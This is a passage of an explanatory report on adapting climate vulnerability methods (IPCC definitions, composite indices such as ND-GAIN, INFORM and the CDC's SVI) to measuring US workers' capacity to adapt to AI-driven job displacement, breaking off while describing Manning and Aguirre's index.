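# Measuring vulnerability to AI job loss with methods from climate adaptation research

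## What do exposure, vulnerability and adaptive capacity mean?

Vulnerability assessment is a set of methods for estimating, before a harmful event, whom it will hurt most and who will recover. Most of the methods come from research on climate change and natural disasters. An assessment often produces an index, which combines indicators such as income, age and housing into a single score for each person, district or country. Since 2025 researchers have built similar indices for workers who may lose their jobs to artificial intelligence. The best known is Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre's index of US workers. Such scores might help a government decide where to send support before automation becomes widespread, but their usefulness depends partly on whether the climate concepts keep their meaning when applied to layoffs instead of floods.

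A house floods because it stands on a floodplain, but the lasting damage depends on the building, the family's savings and whether anyone in the household is frail. Similarly, when an employer buys software that processes invoices and cuts the posts of two accounts clerks, the harm to each can be very different. One clerk, with six months of savings and another employer nearby who wants her skills, may lose a few weeks' pay. The other, aged 58, with no savings and in a town with one large employer, may never earn the old wage again.

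### Two definitions from the IPCC

The standard climate definitions come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), vulnerability is how far a system is both prone to harm from climate change and "unable to cope with" that harm. It depends on the climate change that reaches the system (its exposure), on how strongly the system responds (its sensitivity) and on its adaptive capacity, the ability to adjust so as to limit damage, use opportunities or deal with the consequences. As a formula:

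V = f(E, S, AC)

Vulnerability V rises with exposure E and sensitivity S and falls with adaptive capacity AC. The definition doesn't specify the form of f, so whoever builds an index has to choose one. The IPCC's third report, in 2001, had almost the same wording, but with "or unable to cope" instead of the later "and unable to cope". Under the 2001 wording, a rich household that floods every other year is vulnerable because it is susceptible, whereas under the later wording it must also be unable to cope.

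In 2012 the IPCC published a special report on extreme events and rearranged the parts. Bekaert, Fonton and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Climate Risk Metrics for Policy Action*, trace the change. Risk became the central concept, and it arises where three separate things meet: a hazard (an event or trend that may do harm), exposure (the presence of people or assets where the hazard can reach them) and vulnerability. The main assessment followed two years later, and the IPCC's *AR5 WG II Technical Summary* describes the focus on risk as "new in this report". Vulnerability is now only a "propensity or predisposition to be adversely affected", in the words of the IPCC's *Glossary Annex II*, and it takes in both sensitivity and a lack of capacity to cope and adapt. So:

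R = f(H, E, V), with V = g(S, capacity)

Disaster managers often write risk as a product, hazard × exposure × vulnerability, so if any factor is zero, the risk is zero. Cardona, van Aalst and colleagues likewise say in *Determinants of Risk*, a chapter of the 2012 report, that exposure is necessary for risk but not sufficient. A family on a floodplain with the means to change its house and habits can be exposed without being vulnerable.

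The change makes a large difference to measurement, as an invented example shows. Suppose two districts are scored from 0 to 1 on exposure, sensitivity and lack of capacity. District A scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, and district B scores 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. Averaging all three, as under the 2007 definition, gives each district a vulnerability of 0.5. Leaving out exposure, as under the 2014 definition, gives A 0.3 and B 0.7. District A mostly needs flood defences, while district B seldom floods but needs income and public services. The equal scores of 0.5 hid that difference. Both conventions are still in use. Bekaert and colleagues report that the University of Notre Dame's index for countries includes exposure in vulnerability, while the Global Data Lab's Global Vulnerability Index leaves out both hazard and exposure.

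### An outcome or a starting condition

The term is also ambiguous in a second way, independent of the first. The 2014 glossary distinguishes "outcome" vulnerability, the harm that remains after a hazard has struck and people have adjusted to it, from "contextual" vulnerability, the condition people are in beforehand. Early work on climate adaptation leaned towards the outcome sense. The first chapter of the IPCC's 2012 report describes that literature as treating vulnerability as whatever remains after all other factors are accounted for. Scholars of disasters and political economy favoured the contextual sense. *Social Vulnerability* (Burton, Rufat and Tate, 2018) summarises these scholars' view that vulnerability is an underlying condition that a stress reveals rather than creates.

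Estimating outcome vulnerability requires a forecast of the hazard's size, place and timing, while starting conditions can be measured from present circumstances, such as savings, age, skills and local vacancies. Nobody has a reliable forecast of which occupations will shrink and when, so an index of starting conditions is much more practical for studying AI and work.

It also rests on the assumption that the same conditions matter whatever the shock. Cardona and colleagues accept this only in part. They argue that vulnerability to a financial crisis does not imply vulnerability to natural hazards, and that people who are vulnerable to hurricanes may not be vulnerable to landslides. But they also argue that poverty and a lack of social support make things worse under any hazard. A clerk's savings would plausibly help her in any shock. The value of her office skills to other employers is more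 specific to the shock, because it depends on whether AI is also reducing demand in the jobs she would move to.

The same chapter concludes, with high confidence, that intensity and exposure explain losses better than vulnerability in the most extreme weather events, and that vulnerability matters more as events become milder and more frequent. If job loss follows the same pattern, which is a guess, an index of workers' starting conditions would be more informative about moderate waves of layoffs than about a collapse in demand across many occupations.

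### Coping and adapting

The IPCC distinguishes coping capacity from adaptive capacity, though writers often use the terms interchangeably. Coping means getting through an emergency with existing resources, while adapting means reorganising for future conditions. Communities that cope repeatedly without time to recover can use up the resources they need to adapt. Similarly, a displaced clerk who pays rent from her savings is coping, but each month leaves her less money for a training course or a move to another city. Cardona and colleagues also point out that being able to cope doesn't guarantee being able to adapt. A worker with generous severance pay and obsolete skills will get through the first six months easily but may struggle for the next decade.

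The Dutch lowlands show how much adaptation can reduce the risk from a stable hazard. The IPCC estimates that the lifetime risk of dying in a flood there was above 5% in the stormy 13th and 14th centuries. It has since fallen to about 0.01%. Storminess did not decline, so the fall came from better protection. That protection took centuries of dike building, drainage and private capital, and workers may have far less time to adapt to AI.

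### Carrying the terms over to AI and work

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues brought the climate parallel into AI governance in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They describe two ways to reduce harm from AI. One is to change which capabilities developers build and who gets access to them, which they compare to cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The other is adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given capability. They argue that as more organisations become able to train powerful models, the models themselves become harder to control, so society has to rely more on adaptation.

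Their framework follows a chain from a system's development and diffusion to its use, an initial harm and the wider impact. Adaptation can act at the last three stages, by making a harmful use less likely (avoidance), by stopping the use from causing the initial harm (defence), or by limiting what follows from that harm (remedy). In the clerk's case, a tax that made replacing her less attractive would be avoidance, a rule that moved her to other work would be defence, and retraining or wage insurance would be remedy. The paper's own examples are election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers. It mentions job loss only in a footnote, where Bernardi and colleagues note that people whose compensation exceeded their old wages would be financially better off. They call the capacity to adapt "resilience" and do not score it, but the Societal Capacity Assessment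 Framework later proposed indicators for doing so.

For an individual worker the climate terms translate as follows.

| Term | Flooded household | Displaced clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A river flood | A fall in demand for clerks as employers automate |
| Exposure (climate sense) | The house stands on the floodplain | Her job, or her town's economy, lies where the fall in demand can reach |
| Sensitivity | A ground-floor home, a frail resident | Her wage pays most of the household's bills |
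| Coping capacity | Cash, a relative with a spare room | Savings, unemployment benefit |
| Adaptive capacity | Means to raise the house or leave | Skills other employers want, vacancies nearby, freedom to move |
| Vulnerability | How badly a flood would hurt this family | How much losing the job would cost her |

Displacement here means the involuntary loss of a job because the employer eliminates it, and it is the event through which the hazard causes harm. Resignations do not count. Nor do cases where software takes over half of a clerk's tasks but she keeps her job, although she may still suffer lower pay or duller work.

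The term in the second row, exposure, can be confusing because labour economists already use it for something else. They define AI exposure as the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whereas climate exposure describes whether people are where a hazard can reach them. If an office block empties after layoffs, the staff of a café below it are exposed in the climate sense because demand falls, yet serving coffee scores low on AI exposure. In the climate scheme, an AI exposure score sits somewhere between hazard and sensitivity. Like a hazard map, it describes what a technology could do, and like a sensitivity rating, it describes how strongly an occupation would respond. It does not estimate whether employers will cut jobs.

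### How AI exposure is scored

The most widely used scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They started from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, which lists 19,265 tasks for 1,016 occupations. Human annotators, and separately the language model GPT-4, sorted the work into three main classes:

- E0, no exposure: a large language model saves little or no time, or lowers quality.
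- E1, direct exposure: the model alone cuts the time for the task by at least half at equal quality.
- E2: the model alone would not do so, but additional software built on top of it could.

Equal quality means that the recipient of the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The 50% threshold is "somewhat arbitrary", as the team concede; they chose it partly because annotators could interpret it easily. An occupation's main score, called β, is then

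β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

where E1 and E2 are the shares of its tasks in each class, and tasks that O\*NET marks as "core" count double. The half weight stands for the extra investment that additional software requires. Suppose a clerk's occupation has four core tasks, worth 0.2 each, and two supplementary ones, worth 0.1 each. One core and one supplementary task fall in E1, two core tasks in E2 and the rest in E0. Then E1 is 0.3, E2 is 0.4 and β is 0.5. Counting E1 alone gives 0.3, a lower bound the team call α, and counting E2 in full gives 0.7, their upper bound ζ.

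Eloundou and colleagues used β to estimate that about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with more than half. These figures are not forecasts of job loss, because the researchers did not predict the pace of adoption and their measure does not separate uses that help a worker from uses that replace one. They also warn that their analysis largely fails if lists of tasks describe most jobs poorly.

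GPT-4 and the human annotators agreed on 80.8% of E1 judgements, but chance could explain most of that agreement. Each put only about 15% of tasks in E1, and two raters who did so at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their E1 labels was only 0.22, compared with 0.59 for β.

The scores are also dated. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication by Yin and colleagues that applied the same rubric with three newer models and found that mean exposure diverged 3.6-fold. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) reports a relabelling in which fewer tasks fell in the class that needs extra software, since current AI agents can operate digital tools themselves. More tasks fell in E0, because this time the models had to consult evidence about physical and in-person requirements. The paper recommends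 treating old scores as measurements of AI at a particular date, because its capabilities keep changing. The 2023 scores are still used, however. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) takes the GPT-4 version of β as its main measure, but cautions that β does not record workers actually completing tasks with AI.

### Three ways to check an index

A convergence test checks whether two indices of the same thing agree. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) proposes a new exposure measure whose scores correlate with β at 0.91 to 0.92. The correlation drops to between 0.38 and 0.43 among the tasks left after screening out physical work. Most of the agreement seems to come from both measures separating desk jobs from manual ones, which does not help much in comparing two kinds of office worker.

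Measures can also agree because they share inputs. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven measures, one of which combines records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models with the feasibility ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, so some of its overlap with β is built in. The same problem arises with AI judges. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) used three outside language models to settle disputed labels, and acknowledged that models from the same period, using the same rubric, might share the same beliefs.

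A robustness test changes the choices made in building an index and measures how far scores and ranks move. For example, the 0.5 weight in the exposure formula could have been 0 or 1. By the human ratings, with all tasks counted equally, the share of occupations with at least half their tasks exposed is 2.3% with a weight of 0, 21.6% with 0.5 and 47.3% with 1. The number of "highly exposed" occupations therefore depends heavily on one judgement about software that mostly did not exist in 2023. Ranks may change less than counts, and a full test would check both.

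An outcome test compares scores set before a shock with the harm people suffer afterwards. Burton and colleagues ran one for Hurricane Sandy, which struck New York and New Jersey in 2012. They used three methods to score 3,950 census tracts on the same variables, taken from 2008 to 2012 census data, and compared the scores with federal records of verified losses, approved aid applications, damaged housing and uninsured renters. These records measure harm imperfectly, since the count of approved applicants partly reflects who knew how to apply. According to Bekaert and colleagues, few climate indices have yet been tested this way.

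An outcome test is still needed because two indices can agree with each other, and hold steady under every change of weights, while both measure something unrelated to who gets hurt. For workers, such a test would mean scoring people before a wave of layoffs and then following their earnings for years.

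## How do climate researchers turn vulnerability into a score?

Researchers build a vulnerability score in much the same order for any hazard. They decide what they are measuring and for whom, choose indicators, put the indicators on a common scale, weight them and combine them into one number. The IPCC's definitions leave most of these choices open, and each choice involves an assumption about how people come to harm.

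### Concept, unit and indicators

The data an index needs depend on the concept it measures. An index of risk needs data on floods or storms, while an index of vulnerability in the IPCC's newer sense should contain none. The size of the area scored limits who can use the result. A national score helps a donor choose between governments but doesn't show that a rich country has a poor district. Scores for smaller areas show more of these differences, but the data behind them are worse. *How Valid Are Social Vulnerability Models?* (Rufat, Tate and colleagues, 2019) used US census tracts as a compromise between its flood maps, which had a resolution of three metres, and census survey estimates, whose errors grow as areas shrink.

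Even tract-level figures are averages of many households. Price, Rigby and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Spatial Vulnerability Index for Environmental Health*, scored Australian districts for vulnerability to heat, cold and air pollution. They used area figures because, for legal and ethical reasons, they could not get linked records on individuals. A frail pensioner in a prosperous district therefore gets the same score as everyone else there.

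No statistics office records "ability to recover", so researchers who build vulnerability indices use proxies. Price and colleagues say that no two indices in the literature use the same set of variables. Much of the reasoning behind the proxies for adaptive capacity comes from two papers.

The economists Gary Yohe and Richard Tol published the first in 2002, under the title *Indicators for Social and Economic Coping Capacity*. They started from a particular protective measure, such as raising a dike, and asked what would allow a society to carry it out. Their answer was a list of eight determinants:

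- the technical options available
- resources, and how evenly people share them
- the institutions that make decisions
- human capital, including education
- social capital, including property rights
- ways to spread risk, such as insurance
- decision-makers' credibility and their ability to handle information
- the public's understanding of where the threat comes from

Yohe and Tol treated the determinants as links in a chain, so that the weakest sets the limit:

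contribution of a measure = efficacy × lowest feasibility score

Suppose higher dikes would remove 80% of a flood problem, and they score 0.9 for financial feasibility but only 0.3 for institutional feasibility. The method uses the lower feasibility score, so their contribution is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and more money would not raise it. Yohe and Tol applied the method to six ways of reducing flooding along the Rhine in the Netherlands, with scores based on expert judgement.

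In *The Determinants of Vulnerability and Adaptive Capacity at the National Level* (2005), Nick Brooks, Neil Adger and Mick Kelly compared a long list of national statistics with deaths from climate-related disasters, added up by decade, and kept the 11 that tracked deaths closely. These were sanitation, calorie intake, life expectancy, maternal mortality, three measures of literacy and four of governance and political rights. The researchers associated adaptive capacity mainly with governance, civil and political rights, and literacy.

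Choosing indicators this way ties them to a harm that really happened, but only to that one. A farmer who survives a flood but loses everything does not appear in the death count. Disaster deaths also cannot provide an independent test of an index if they were used to choose its indicators. Chen, Noble and colleagues (2024) leave the impact of recent disasters out of ND-GAIN, the University of Notre Dame's country index, partly so that others can use those data to check it (*University of Notre Dame Global Adaptation Initiative Country Index Technical Report*).

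Most later indices use the same few kinds of resources. The reasons in the table come from Smits and Huisman, who built the Global Data Lab Vulnerability Index at Radboud University in the Netherlands.

| Resource | Why it should reduce harm | Indicators in ND-GAIN | Indicators in the Global Data Lab index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Pays for preparation and recovery | None directly | GDP per person; share of people living on under $3.65 a day |
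| Education | Helps people understand warnings and respond | Education, under "readiness" | Average years of schooling |
| Health | Sick, very young and old people suffer more | Medical staff; child malnutrition | Life expectancy |
| Institutions | Governments can plan, and act in a crisis | Political stability, control of corruption, rule of law, regulatory quality | Average of six World Bank governance measures |
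| Infrastructure | Clean water prevents disease, and phones carry warnings | Electricity, sanitation, paved roads, dams | Clean water, electricity, mobile phones |

The two teams disagree about whether to include income. Chen and colleagues exclude GDP per person because poor countries already score badly on indicators linked to poverty, so including it would penalise them twice. Smits and Huisman include both GDP and poverty because they think a region's wealth and its households' poverty each affect the harm.

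Researchers must also decide how to handle missing data. If a country has never reported an indicator, ND-GAIN leaves it out of that country's average, which is equivalent to assuming that the country would have scored its average on the other indicators. INFORM, a European Commission and UN index of the risk of humanitarian crises, uses zero for some missing values, such as the population exposed to Ebola, because a gap there means that nobody is at risk.

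### From raw data to a rank

Suppose an emergency planner wants to rank three invented counties, Alder, Birch and Cedar, on three indicators: income per head, the share of residents over 65 and the share of households without a car. Dollars and percentages do not add up, so the planner first converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1. Under min-max scaling, the most common method to do this by hand,

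score = (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

A high income reduces vulnerability, so the planner subtracts the income result from 1. Each cell below shows the raw figure followed by the score.

| County | Income per head | Over 65 | No car | Average | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $24,000 → 1.00 | 18% → 0.75 | 4% → 0.00 | 0.58 | 1 (most vulnerable) |
| Birch | $42,000 → 0.10 | 20% → 1.00 | 5% → 0.10 | 0.40 | 2 |
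| Cedar | $44,000 → 0.00 | 12% → 0.00 | 14% → 1.00 | 0.33 | 3 |

The scaling already weights the indicators against each other. The $20,000 range in income counts as much as the 8-percentage-point range in over-65s, so each extra percentage point of elderly residents weighs the same as $2,500 less income per head. Nobody chose this ratio, which depends on which three counties are in the data. Adding one very rich county would widen the income range and shrink the differences among the other counties' income scores. When the data are skewed, Chen and colleagues guard against this by ending the range at the 90th or 10th percentile instead of the extreme value.

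Alternatively, the planner can calculate z-scores by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a score of 2 means two standard deviations above the average. This method assumes that distance from the average matters, and outliers keep their full distance. Percentile ranks keep only the order, so three counties score 0, 0.5 and 1 regardless of the gaps between them. Alder and Birch then swap places, because Birch scores 0.5 on income despite being only $2,000 poorer than Cedar.

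Researchers can also use percentiles to compare a place with its own past. Price and colleagues score each Australian region's temperature against that region's historical record, because people acclimatise. A warm week in a cool district can therefore count as more extreme than an equally warm week in a hot one.

The average in the table gives every indicator a weight of one third. Smits and Huisman object that equal weights assume equal effects, which they consider seldom realistic. Experts can set the weights instead, but the result then depends on who sat on the panel. A third option is principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds indicators that rise and fall together and replaces them with a new variable, called a component. Smits and Huisman prefer it because the weights come from the data rather than expert opinion. But PCA measures how closely an indicator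 moves with the others, and uses no data on floods or deaths. An indicator that strongly affects recovery but varies independently of income would get a small weight. Price and colleagues use health outcomes in the weighting, which links the weights to harm but requires good records of it.

The last step is to combine the scores. Bekaert and colleagues point out that adding, the usual method, lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. In the example, Alder's high car ownership offsets some of its poverty. A weakest-link rule like Yohe and Tol's would give each county its worst score, so all three would get 1, since each is the worst on something. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, allows some compensation, but less than adding does.

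### Four designs for the same neighbourhoods

Rufat and colleagues built four models from the same census survey for 3,947 tracts in New York and New Jersey, and later compared them with losses from Hurricane Sandy. Two of the models are called the Social Vulnerability Index but have different abbreviations.

The geographer Susan Cutter and colleagues at the University of South Carolina published the first, SoVI, for US counties in 2003. Its builders group variables according to patterns in the data. Rufat and colleagues turned 27 variables into z-scores, ran a PCA and kept the eight components that each captured more variation than a single original variable. Together these accounted for 71% of the variation. They then named each component after the variables most strongly associated with it. The largest combined income, education, poverty and unemployment. Burton and colleagues describe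 the next step, in which the builder gives each component a positive sign if it should raise vulnerability or a negative sign if it should lower it, then adds the components up.

This procedure has two weaknesses. Adding the components gives them equal weight, although socioeconomic status explained 27.8% of the variation and rent levels only 3.7%. And each component gets a single sign, which may not suit every variable in it. The second-largest component combined the share of women in work, the share of women and the share of Black residents, so a high score on it is hard to interpret. Burton and colleagues also warn that the method depends on subjective decisions at critical stages, although it looks statistical.

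The other index, the SVI, comes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which designed it for emergency planners and public health officials. It has far fewer variables, 15 in the version that Rufat and colleagues used, under four themes: socioeconomic status, household composition and disability, minority status and language, and housing and transport. The CDC ranks every tract on every variable, converts the ranks to percentiles and adds them up:

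percentile rank = (rank − 1) ÷ (number of tracts − 1)

A planner can follow every step and see which theme drives a tract's score. Grouping the variables into themes doesn't change the total, as Rufat and colleagues note, because the total is a sum over the individual variables. A theme's influence therefore depends on how many variables it holds. Housing and transport has five of the 15, while minority status and language has two.

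The weighted pillar model relies on theory and experts where SoVI relies on PCA. Rufat and colleagues sorted 26 variables into five pillars and took the weights from an earlier survey of specialists. That survey used a modified Delphi method, in which a panel answers in rounds and sees the group's replies between rounds. Income per head got 15.9% of the weight and poverty 14.9%, while having no car got 0.9%. The nine socioeconomic variables hold 55% of the weight, and the three housing variables about 4%. Each pillar's score is the sum of its weighted variables, and the index is the average of the five pillars. Because averaging only divides the total by five, the grouping again helps readers without changing any rank. If the researchers had first rescaled each pillar to the same range, the housing pillar would have counted as much as the socioeconomic one.

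The fourth model produces no overall score. To find out which disadvantages occur together, its builders reduced 18 variables to five components, then grouped tracts into five profiles with a clustering method that merges the most similar tracts step by step. One profile had many elderly people and nursing home residents, vacant housing and mobile homes. Another, which covered the Bronx, Brooklyn and Newark, had high rates of poverty, renting and households headed by women, and few cars. A city might send evacuation transport to the first kind of tract and rent support to the second, but a single score would hide the difference between them. However, the profiles can't be used to rank two tracts of the same kind when there is money for only one.

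The three models that do give a score agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.75.

### Three indices of countries

ND-GAIN gives each country two scores. Vulnerability covers six sectors: food, water, health, ecosystem services, human habitat and infrastructure. Each has two indicators of exposure, two of sensitivity and two of adaptive capacity, 36 in all. For health, the exposure indicators are projected changes in insect-borne disease and in deaths from diseases that climate change makes worse. Sensitivity is the slum population and dependence on outside money for health services, and capacity is medical staff and sanitation. The exposure figures are forecasts. For cereal yields, for instance, ND-GAIN averages five crop models and compares 2040–2069 with 1980–2009. Readiness, the second score, has nine indicators of whether a country could put investment in adaptation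 to good use. The two combine as

ND-GAIN = (readiness − vulnerability + 1) × 50

A country with readiness of 0.6 and vulnerability of 0.4 scores 60 out of 100, and higher is better.

ND-GAIN weights its measures equally only within each group, although its *Indicators* page describes all of them as equally weighted. Readiness is the average of an economic, a governance and a social component, and in the 2024 method the economic component consisted of a single indicator, the World Bank's Doing Business scores. Moving that indicator from worst to best adds 16.7 points to a country's total, while the same change in any one of the 36 vulnerability indicators adds 1.4.

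The World Bank had discontinued Doing Business by then, so the most heavily weighted indicator no longer received new data. IMF staff made an adapted version of the index as a stopgap. ND-GAIN (2025) announced that it would switch to the World Bank's successor data set, Business Ready, and according to ND-GAIN's *News & Social* page, the latest edition has done so. The 2025 update ranked 185 countries.

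INFORM follows a different concept. Its three dimensions are hazard and exposure, vulnerability, and lack of coping capacity, so it measures risk and treats coping as separate from vulnerability. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024), in *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*, count 74 indicators for 191 countries in the 2024 edition; the EU's open data portal, data.europa.eu, gives 80. The hazards include conflict as well as floods and epidemics. INFORM's builders put every indicator on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is worst, and combine the dimensions with a geometric mean:

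risk = (hazard and exposure × vulnerability × lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

A country scoring 5 on all three gets 5. One scoring 9, 3 and 3 has the same simple average but gets 4.3, and a country with no hazard gets zero. The zero matches INFORM's reasoning that there is no risk without physical exposure, however severe the event.

Lower down in the index, the same formula has the opposite effect, because the builders reverse the indicators' scores before taking the geometric mean and then reverse the result. In a simplified example, scores of 9 and 1 have a geometric mean of 3. Reversed, they become 1 and 9, whose geometric mean is also 3, and reversing that gives 7. The result is now closer to the bad score, which the builders want when a mild problem should not hide a severe one. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek consider this a smart use of the formula. The 2026 edition of the index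 adds the size and instability of a country's aid and remittance flows, according to the EU's Disaster Risk Management Knowledge Centre. INFORM reports that the UN Development Programme has coordinated the partnership since January 2026.

The Global Data Lab index is by far the simplest of the three. It has 11 indicators under seven headings: economy, education, health, gender, governance, demography and infrastructure. It uses no hazard data. Smits and Huisman ran a PCA on 162 countries for 2015–2020 and took the first component, which explained 66.4% of the variation, as the index. They turned the component's weights into a fixed formula that gives scores from 0 to 100 (most vulnerable), and used it to score 189 countries back to 2000. Because the weights do not change, anyone with the 11 figures can score a province or a past year on the same scale.

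A fixed formula also makes the trade-offs visible. One more year of average schooling lowers a country's score by 0.71 points, as much as about $7,500 more GDP per person does. These rates reflect how schooling and GDP vary together across countries, and Smits and Huisman did not estimate them from data on actual losses.

Even so, the index's scores correlate at 0.89 with ND-GAIN's vulnerability score and at 0.93 with INFORM's coping dimension, although it uses far fewer indicators than either. The most likely explanation is that all three largely measure how developed a country is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ND-GAIN closely tracks national wealth even though GDP is not one of its indicators, and they publish a second version of the scores that adjusts for wealth.

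## How was an adaptive capacity index built for US workers facing AI?

Researchers can score occupations in much the same way as districts or countries. Manning and Aguirre did this in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (January 2026), which covers 356 occupations that employ 95.9% of US workers. Both work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and Manning had already co-written *GPTs are GPTs*, the source of the most widely used AI exposure scores. Later that month, they and two colleagues summarised the paper for policymakers in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, on the website of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

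Manning and Aguirre define adaptive capacity as workers' ability to get through a job transition after displacement with little loss of welfare. In practice, the index focuses on how easily people would find another job and what it would pay. It leaves out other harms, such as insecurity or the loss of the meaning and identity that work provides.

The paper classifies an occupation as vulnerable if it combines high AI exposure with low adaptive capacity. This resembles the IPCC's 2007 definition of vulnerability but has no separate term for sensitivity. The paper scores capacity and exposure separately, so a reader can use either score alone. The capacity score combines savings, which the IPCC would call coping capacity, with transferable skills, which it would call adaptive capacity.

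### Four characteristics and the evidence for them

Workers who lose their jobs involuntarily can have lower and less stable earnings for 15 to 20 years. Manning and Aguirre chose four characteristics that affect the size of these earnings losses and can be measured by occupation with existing data.

| Component | What it measures | Effect on score | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net liquid wealth | Median savings, after unsecured debts and without homes, businesses or vehicles | Raises it | Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), 2022–2024 |
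| Skill transferability | How closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, especially growing ones | Raises it | O\*NET; official employment projections for 2024–2034 |
| Local job density | Workers per square mile in the areas where the occupation's workers are | Raises it | Lightcast, a commercial data firm, 2023 |
| Age | Share of workers aged 55 or over | Lowers it | American Community Survey, 2024 |

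Union membership, income and how routine the work is may also matter. Manning and Aguirre left these out of the main index, partly for lack of data and partly because their separate effects are unclear.

There is good evidence that savings reduce the financial harm of losing a job. Chetty showed in 2008 that people with more liquid savings suffer less financial distress after a job loss and can afford to search for longer. Andersen and colleagues found in 2023 that Danish households cut their spending by only 30% of the income they lost, and that liquid balances made up half of their self-insurance. It is much less certain that savings also lead to a better job. Card and colleagues found in 2007 that severance pay worth two months' earnings lengthened job searches without meaningfully raising later wages. In Austria, nine more weeks of unemployment benefit raised wages in the next job by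 0.5%, while a German study found that longer benefits lowered them. Manning and Aguirre therefore justify including savings in the index by pointing to living costs and job security. The Brookings summary goes further than the paper when it describes people with little wealth as "forced into lower-quality employment".

The evidence is also strong for older workers. Farber found that displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44. Couch and Placzek estimated that older workers' earnings losses were more than twice those of younger workers. Older people also retrain, move house and change occupation less often. But Kletzer and Fairlie found that young displaced men earned 18.3% less at first and still 9.1% less after five years, and Bartal and colleagues reported in 2025 that the cost of job loss is U-shaped, highest for the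 youngest and the oldest. The main version of the index counts only the share of workers aged 55 or over, so an occupation full of 22-year-olds scores well on age even though its workers may lose more than 40-year-olds would.

The case for including density in the index relies partly on evidence from Sweden. An earlier version of Athey, Simon and colleagues (2026), *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, found that population density was among the best predictors of how much earnings displaced workers lost, with much larger losses in sparse areas. In the United States, Bleakley and Lin found that people who lost their jobs in plant closures were less likely to have to change occupation if they were in denser areas, so they could keep using their skills. This advantage depends on other local employers needing workers in the same occupation.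 They usually do after a single plant closes, but AI could reduce the demand for clerks at every employer in a city at once.

Nawakitphaitoon and Ormiston estimate that displaced workers' earnings losses are 1% to 4% smaller when their skills are 10 percentage points more transferable. Neffke and colleagues found that displaced workers who moved to jobs demanding more skill caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved to less demanding jobs never did. Many studies measure skill by education, but the findings on education conflict. Braga found that displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their wages, against 3% for high school dropouts, whereas the Swedish study linked more education to smaller losses. Manning and Aguirre therefore compare the content of occupations directly.

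### Turning the data into four numbers

For wealth, they take the median net liquid wealth W of an occupation's workers and calculate

log(max(W, 1))

Because of the logarithm, going from $2,000 to $20,000 adds as much as going from $20,000 to $200,000. That is reasonable, since a second $20,000 matters less than the first. But the formula also sets every value below $1 to $1, so going from nothing to $1,000 adds as much as going from $1,000 to $1 million. An occupation whose median worker owes $15,000 also gets the same value as one whose median worker has no savings and no debt.

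Papanikolaou (2025), in *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"*, suggested also calculating a version of the index that includes home equity, because a house is the main form of saving for many families.

Transferability takes three steps. O\*NET rates how important each of many skills and work activities is in each occupation. Manning and Aguirre first convert each rating to a percentile among US workers. They then compare every pair of occupations by cosine similarity, which treats each occupation's percentiles as a list of numbers and measures whether two lists have the same proportions. Since percentiles are never negative, the result lies between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical proportions). Finally, they average an occupation's similarity to the others:

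T = Σ [employment × similarity × (1 + growth)] ÷ Σ [employment × (1 + growth)]

The sum covers the possible destination occupations, and growth is each one's projected change in employment from 2024 to 2034. Suppose a clerk has two possible destinations. One employs 1 million people, has a similarity of 0.9 and will shrink by 10%. The other employs 2 million, has a similarity of 0.6 and will grow by 20%. Then T = (1 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.6 × 1.2) ÷ (1 × 0.9 + 2 × 1.2) = 2.25 ÷ 3.3, or 0.68. Without the growth terms, T would be 0.70, so even this large difference in growth changes the result little.

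Because T is an average over the whole economy, it measures how much an occupation resembles US jobs in general. But a displaced worker needs only one good match, and someone whose skills fit a single large occupation perfectly and no others would score badly. Cosine similarity also ignores the level of skill. An occupation at the 20th percentile for writing and the 40th for arithmetic gets a similarity of 1 with another at the 40th and 80th, because the proportions are the same. So the measure treats moves to more and less demanding work alike, although Neffke and colleagues found that the two have very different effects on later earnings.

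Manning and Aguirre measure density by dividing the total number of workers in each urban area by its size in square miles and taking the logarithm. For each occupation, they average these logs, weighting each area by its share of the occupation's workers. If 60% of an occupation works in an area with 1,000 workers per square mile and 40% in an area with 50, the average of the logs is 5.7, which corresponds to about 300 workers per square mile. The same weighted average without logs would be 620. Using logs limits the influence of a few very dense cities. The measure covers the whole local labour market, so it does not show how many local employers hire for that particular occupation.

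The index includes occupations with as few as 15 respondents in the SIPP survey, and a median from 15 people can be far from the occupation's true median. Manning and Aguirre point out that the survey aims to represent the population rather than each occupation. About 15% of occupations also lacked O\*NET skill ratings, so Manning and Aguirre estimated the ratings from the most similar occupations, using k-nearest neighbours.

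### Combining them into one score

The four numbers have different units, and Manning and Aguirre combine them as follows:

1. They replace extreme values with the 1st or 99th percentile, counting each occupation in proportion to its employment.
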